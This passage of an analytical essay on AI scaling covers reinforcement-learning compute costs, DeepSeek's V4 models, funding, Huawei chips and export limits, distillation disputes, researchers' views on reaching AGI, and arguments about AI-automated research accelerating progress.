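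He thinks the early gains were inexpensive only because laboratories started with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total cost of training when pre-training stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.1 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
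| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |

In July 2025 xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached 100%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicts that the compute used for reasoning training will grow quickly until it makes up much of total training compute, then slow to the total's growth rate of about fourfold a year.

Ord also estimated what it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had typically required a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. Other researchers had estimated that the same improvement would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, or 1,000,000 times the compute, which for Grok 4 would take about five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that laboratories would have to rely on longer reasoning, which costs money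 every time someone uses the model. In an example he had examined earlier, most of a reasoning model's advantage came from a chain of thought about 30 times longer.

The figure of 1,000,000 is uncertain because it depends on a slope that Ord estimated from a chart without numbers. If better methods doubled the slope, the increase would be 1,000-fold, or three tenfold steps instead of six. That would still be worse than pre-training but no longer absurd. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he allowed for roughly two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and expected only "a bit of slowdown" that year.

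### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the price of the result fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that prices generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

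The savings come from distillation, shorter reasoning and better chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate them, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work. It also doubts Ord's slope, because Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as DeepSeek's method on similar tests, though with much less compute than OpenAI had used.

Falling prices don't refute Ord's main point, because they apply to abilities that some model already has. A laboratory that wants a new ability still has to pay the initial price, before it falls. Falling prices matter more for how soon many people could afford an AGI than for whether anyone can build the first one.

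In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether the growing length of tasks that agents complete hides growing costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a larger job takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. On this view, inference scaling explains a gain only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood's researchers compared these costs across successive leading models and found no such rise for tasks at each model's time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every three months even when the researchers capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost. This is better evidence about useful work than the o1 charts, and it suggests that agents' recent gains did not come mainly from spending more per task.

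### Whether this is still brute force

Laboratories use more total compute than they did before o1, and they still get predictable gains from adding it. Reinforcement learning is also one of the general methods Sutton recommended, because it lets a system discover solutions instead of copying them. In this sense, the shift continued the strategy of scaling.

The formula attributed to DeepSeek does not explain R1's improvement over V3 well. R1 had the same number of parameters as V3 and learned from the same pre-training text. If R1-Zero's chip-hours count as extra compute, the product of model size, data and compute rises by about 4%, far too little to account for R1's lead on Epoch AI's index. Most of the gain came from a new way to use compute. Scale became important again once laboratories had that method. OpenAI, for example, used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3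 as for o1.

The formula also has no term for when a laboratory uses its compute. Compute used in pre-training improves every later answer, while extra reasoning improves only the answer being produced. Two companies with the same total compute could divide it very differently and end up with different models, prices and scores.

Its data term fits even less well. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own tokens, so a laboratory can have as many as it can pay for. But it needs problems of the right difficulty and graders that reliably recognise a good answer. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams that build such training tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want to do well on. If so, scores will rise faster than general ability. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up on tests weighted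 towards mathematics and programming, where graders are easy to build. Graders are much harder to build for tasks such as giving legal advice or managing a long project. A laboratory that added chips without new problems would gain little once its model was near the ceiling.

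## 2026: what laboratories are building and what researchers expect

DeepSeek spent 2026 adding parameters, training text and chips, although it had become famous for needing little hardware. Its plans are a useful test of whether a laboratory that uses compute efficiently still wants more of it.

### DeepSeek's larger models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released in preview in April. The compute figures below are estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

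| | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | V4-Flash (2026) | V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek's turn to scale was still modest by industry standards when it released V4-Pro. The model took about three times V3's compute. The two releases were 16 months apart, so compute grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, less than half the fivefold annual rate that the International AI Safety Report gives for the largest models. V4-Pro also used only about a quarter of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

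The two V4 models, Pro and Flash, are a fairly clean test of the effect of scale because they share a design and were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Pro, the larger one, used nearly four times the compute. DeepSeek found that Flash had less factual knowledge than Pro but did about as well on reasoning tests when it could reason for longer. Extra inference compute therefore made up for having fewer parameters in reasoning but not in factual knowledge, which a model can't work out by reasoning longer. Flash also matched Pro on several agent tests but fell behind on the harder ones. Better methods and data helped Flash too. Before post-training, it beat the V3.2 base model on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, although its pre-training took less compute than the original V3's.

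DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company was training a larger model, with 2 trillion parameters, and planned one with 8 trillion, according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard (2026). Chinese media estimated that the smaller model would need 50 to 60 trillion tokens and the equivalent of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate includes no training time, but it is plausible. If the model uses the same share of its parameters per token as V4-Pro, training it on 55 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed V3's chips sustained, 30,000 of them would finish in about 23 days, compared with eleven months for the 2,048 chips that trained V3.

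The supply of text starts to matter for the 8-trillion-parameter model. Training it on the same 55 trillion tokens would take four times as much compute as training the 2-trillion-parameter model. If DeepSeek increased the text in proportion to the parameters, as the 2022 scaling study recommends, it would need 16 times as much compute and 220 trillion tokens. That is more than half of the roughly 400 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated as the effective stock of public human text.

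### Whether V4.1 Pro is out

Market watchers took the 2-trillion-parameter model to be DeepSeek V4.1 Pro and expected it in the second half of October. It did not appear then, and it seems to have still been unreleased at the start of December. On 10 November, the newest entry in DeepSeek's list of releases (2026) was a minor update on 17 October to V4.1-Flash, a smaller model. On 1 December, the company still presented V4.1-Flash as the model handling its traffic.

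Claims appeared in early November that DeepSeek had begun testing it on some users. The best evidence, described in 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), came from a developer with a private set of 50 tasks. V4-Pro's August version had completed 24 of them, and the model he reached in November completed 32. But DeepSeek (2026) had announced in September that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1 Pro came out, so he may have been measuring V4.1-Flash.

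The jump is also smaller than it looks. The test gave credit for completing a task three times in a row, and the two versions scored about the same when one success was enough. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, raising the success rate per attempt from 78% to 86% would produce the whole reported gain, from 48% to 64% of tasks completed three times in a row.

### The data centre and the money behind it

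Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek wants to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometres from Beijing. DeepSeek has not confirmed the size, but it has advertised for a senior data-centre engineer in Ulanqab (Global Times, 2026), which is independent evidence for the location.

A second Bloomberg report, also based on unnamed sources, says that the site will hold at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* adds that these chips account for only part of the planned gigawatt of capacity. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had responded publicly by 8 September, according to 第一财经.

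The chips are meant for running models. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek has no current plan to train on them and still relies on Nvidia for training. But according to The Information, Liang calls the use of Huawei and other Chinese chips for training one of the company's biggest strategic bets and says it must succeed. He expected the first deliveries between late 2026 and early 2027. Both accounts can be right if DeepSeek plans to use Huawei chips for inference first and for training later. Training on Chinese chips is possible in principle, since the delivery company Meituan said in June that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them, but that doesn't show it is economical for a leading model.

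DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026). A second round followed in October. Bloomberg's unnamed sources put it at about 100 billion yuan, after DeepSeek had raised its target twice. The Information reported 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, figures that 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) repeats. The amounts remain unofficial, but company records confirm the round and many of its investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

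The rounds total over 150 billion yuan, or roughly $22 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

### What Liang reportedly told investors

In a transcript of remarks to investors that circulated online, Liang describes computing power as the gap with the United States. According to a note on the transcript, neither he nor DeepSeek confirmed it, so it may be inaccurate, but the view is consistent with his complaint in 2024 that the company's problem was chips, not money.

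His reported route to AGI runs through continual learning and self-improvement before it reaches AI with a physical body. Continual learning means that a model goes on learning from its work after release. Today's models mostly don't, since developers fix the parameters when training ends. If continual learning requires a new method, buying more chips will not provide it. *DeepSeek-V4* links it to the company's existing work, saying that handling very long texts lays a foundation for "future paradigms like online learning". For example, a model might use a context of a million tokens to keep a record of what it has done, without changing its parameters.

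Liang reportedly said that embodiment may be the end point for DeepSeek. IT之家 (2026) reports that the company began quietly recruiting for robotics in mid-November and had not yet posted the jobs on its website. One applicant got the impression that DeepSeek wanted people with experience in large-scale training. If that is accurate, the company expects scale to matter in robotics as well.

Some of the other hiring is for work on tasks and software. In September the head of the team that builds DeepSeek's agent software offered about 150 engineering jobs, explaining that data, machines, training tasks, tests and simulated environments were growing so fast that the old systems might not cope. 联合早报's *DeepSeek扩大AI代理团队招聘 加速布局自动化办公* summarises later listings for people to find out what office agents cannot yet do and build data to teach them.

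### What DeepSeek does with its savings

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third of V4-Pro's total. Its network has two halves of 20 layers each. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, presumably because only written tokens go through both halves. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. A request with 98,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would need about half the arithmetic that it would if every token used 16 billion parameters.

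The larger saving is in the attention memory, which DeepSeek had already compressed in V3. V4 compresses it further by merging the entries for several neighbouring tokens into one. Some layers then read only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge more tokens at a time and read all the merged entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's attention memory is a tenth the size of V3.2's. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory beside the chip as the previous generation, and an eighth as much disk storage. The Chinese version of DeepSeek's announcement page gives the total reduction since its first model as 437-fold.

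DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on performance, speed and cost, and it has started withdrawing the larger model. If the claim is right, a smaller model overtook one with three times as many parameters in under five months. DeepSeek combined a new design, new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from better techniques and how much from extra compute after pre-training.

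DeepSeek presents V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a family designed for larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report, calls the model a starting point for "continued scaling efforts" and describes plans to scale the architecture, pre-training and post-training together. The researchers also compressed attention to support scaling. In ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens, which they saw as an obstacle to further gains from longer reasoning.

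Increased use has taken up the savings anyway. Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many companies' models, sent 59.2 trillion tokens through V4.1-Flash in the second week of November, four times as many as two months earlier, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. That is more than V4-Pro processed in its entire pre-training. Other companies may have served part of this traffic, because anyone can download the model. Still, DeepSeek limited free use on 16 November because it lacked chips and data centres. Its service had also gone down for about five hours in October, which some experts cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* attributed to too little computing power.

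Amodei predicted this pattern in January 2025, when he argued that AI companies spend their savings on stronger models. DeepSeek's case shows that cheaper models also attract more use, which requires more chips. The Chinese laboratory Z.AI is following a similar path. It claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models of 2 to 3 trillion, but it was also preparing a model of about 3 trillion at the same time.

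### Limits on growth

Chinese companies expect to keep building larger models. In Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, an analyst forecasts that most leading Chinese models will have 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027 and that computing costs will rise, perhaps several times over. Beijing Daily reporter 孙 writes that Z.AI has its own gigawatt site filled with Chinese chips, that Alibaba said it would spend far more on computing centres than the 380 billion yuan it had promised over three years, and that Tencent's capital spending rose 84% in a single quarter.

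In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Electricity and chip production were the tightest limits it examined. Such a run would use about 20,000 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. If that increase were split evenly between model size and data, the run would need about 140 times V4-Pro's tokens, or some 4,700 trillion, which is more than ten times the effective stock of public text. If Epoch AI is right, the supply of text will limit ordinary pre-training before chips or electricity do, and most of the additional compute will have to go into reinforcement learning, synthetic data or running models.

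DeepSeek's most immediate limit is the supply of chips. Huawei will make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026 because advanced memory is scarce, and it has other customers. Bloomberg's sources think DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. The work on attention memory is therefore more valuable than a saving in arithmetic would be, since it reduces the amount of memory needed. These shortages may also help explain why The Information's list of investors includes CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, and SMIC, the country's main contract chipmaker.

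The Huawei chips are also slower than Nvidia's. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them, with about two hours of live data. 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%* reports that each 950DT generated text at about 42% of the rate of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. At that rate, 160,000 of them generate text about as fast as 67,000 Blackwells. A Deutsche Bank analyst quoted in the article estimated a gross margin of at most about 80% on this text-generation service, but she thinks large-scale pre-training still depends on leading foreign chips.

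Since 19 November, a new American rule has required Chinese companies to get licences for large amounts of computing from advanced US chips in data centres abroad. DeepSeek's rival Moonshot rents much of its training capacity overseas. According to an unnamed source in The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to this capacity completely. If the source is right, Moonshot, which knows how to train efficiently, doesn't believe that better methods could make up for the missing chips within a year.

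Power seems a smaller problem in Inner Mongolia. Wind and solar power supply about two-thirds of the electricity around Ulanqab, and data centres in Hohhot, the regional capital, pay about a third of the Beijing price for electricity.

According to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*, each Huawei chip running V4.1-Flash brought in 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. If all 160,000 did so around the clock, they would bring in about 165 billion yuan a year, slightly more than both funding rounds. But an unconfirmed report in September put DeepSeek's annual revenue at $500 million, so sales would have to rise about 50-fold to reach that. The investment makes sense only if use keeps growing at roughly its autumn pace, or if the next models are worth much more to customers than the current ones.

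### What the lag of open models can show

People often cite open models as evidence that a strong model needs little compute. DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that its best model trailed the leading closed ones by about 3 to 6 months in reasoning. Proponents argue that if a company with far fewer chips is only that far behind, the extra chips have helped its rivals very little.

The implied saving depends on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. If it falls threefold each year, a model that arrives 3 to 6 months late should need 1.3 to 1.7 times less compute than the one it matches. If it falls 20-fold each year, which is Scher's estimate for catching up, the later model should need 2.1 to 4.5 times less. Closed laboratories don't publish their training compute, so nobody can check whether DeepSeek's actual saving was larger.

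The estimate of the lag is uncertain because it comes from DeepSeek and is based on standard reasoning tests. On broader knowledge, V4-Pro trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by early September the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked DeepSeek fifteenth on its index, behind three other Chinese developers. Release dates are also misleading, since a closed laboratory may have a stronger model for months before releasing it.

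Distillation is a more serious problem, because somebody else has paid for the stronger model's compute. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits architectural changes.

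The American companies have since made distillation harder, which offers a rough test of whether Chinese laboratories owe their low costs to their own methods. If they do, losing access should hardly slow them, but the Standard's unnamed sources say it has slowed them. According to these sources, Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model is late partly because of the lost access, and Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as substitutes. These are a few anonymous accounts, and restrictions on computing now affect the same companies, so the two causes will be hard to separate. Still, the accounts suggest that a laboratory with little compute could do less than the short lag implies if no one else had gone first.

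### Who expects scale to be enough

Sam Altman wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. The main evidence for that confidence is that models' loss has fallen and their benchmark scores have risen since 2017. On this view, the next few rounds of investment will fix today's failures at long office projects, just as earlier rounds fixed GPT-3's failures at arithmetic.

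This position is broader than it was in 2020, because few of its supporters now mean pre-training alone. DeepSeek's plan to scale architecture, pre-training and post-training together is typical. The broader position is more plausible but harder to refute, because its supporters can count almost any new training method as more scaling. The claim can be tested only if they say in advance which methods they count as already known. Continual learning is a good test because Liang reportedly considers it a step toward AGI, and no laboratory has shown that existing methods can achieve it.

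In the largest relevant survey of researchers, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in a panel report in March 2025. The result is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because respondents could reasonably disagree about whether "current approaches" included reasoning models, which were then a few months old. They also answered before nearly all the gains of 2025 and 2026. Such surveys are better evidence of what researchers find convincing than of what will work. Still, many respondents know the methods well and have less to gain from large data centres than the executives who predict success.

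### Why LeCun and Marcus want new ideas

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has given two main reasons why language models will not reach human-level intelligence. One concerns errors. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and can't recover, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes an average of one error per thousand tokens and can't recover from any of them, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover has become much less plausible. Reasoning models do recover from mistakes, and they solve hard problems with chains of thought far longer than this formula would allow.

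His other argument is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, most of it about how the physical world behaves. That is about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that AI must learn from video and similar data, with designs that make abstract predictions of what will happen instead of filling in every detail.

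DeepSeek's interest in images and robots suggests that it accepts part of this. But supporters of scale can answer that video is simply more data, and that people blind from birth still grow up able to reason about the world. The remaining disagreement is over whether the present kind of network could learn physics from enough video, which the scaling laws for text don't settle.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and may stop holding, as Moore's law did. He wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training. The title has not been a good forecast of the following four years, but his recommendation has done better, as laboratories now surround their models with ordinary programs that run code,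 check answers and manage memory. Such software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Marcus can fairly call this a step towards hybrid systems, though the parts that improved most through training were still neural networks.

Sutskever stands between these critics and the laboratories, since he expects further gains from scale but thinks that something important will be missing.

### AI that does the research

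A third group expects the missing ideas to come from AI itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition under which AI-driven research would accelerate. Suppose AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient each time cumulative research doubles. More efficient software lets AI systems do proportionally more research on the same chips, which improves the software again. If r is above 1, each doubling of research takes less time than the one before. With r = 1.2, it takes 13% less time. With r = 0.8, it takes 15% more, and progress slows unless something else speeds it up.

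Eth and Davidson interpret the limited evidence as pointing to an r above 1. But much of that evidence comes from past efficiency gains, which happened while the stock of chips was growing quickly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of those gains depended on larger training runs, then part of the apparently high r came from growth in compute and would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

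The calculation also assumes there are enough chips for the AI researchers and their experiments. In November DeepSeek did not have enough even for its free users. A laboratory in that position could give AI researchers more capacity only by turning away customers or postponing its next training run.
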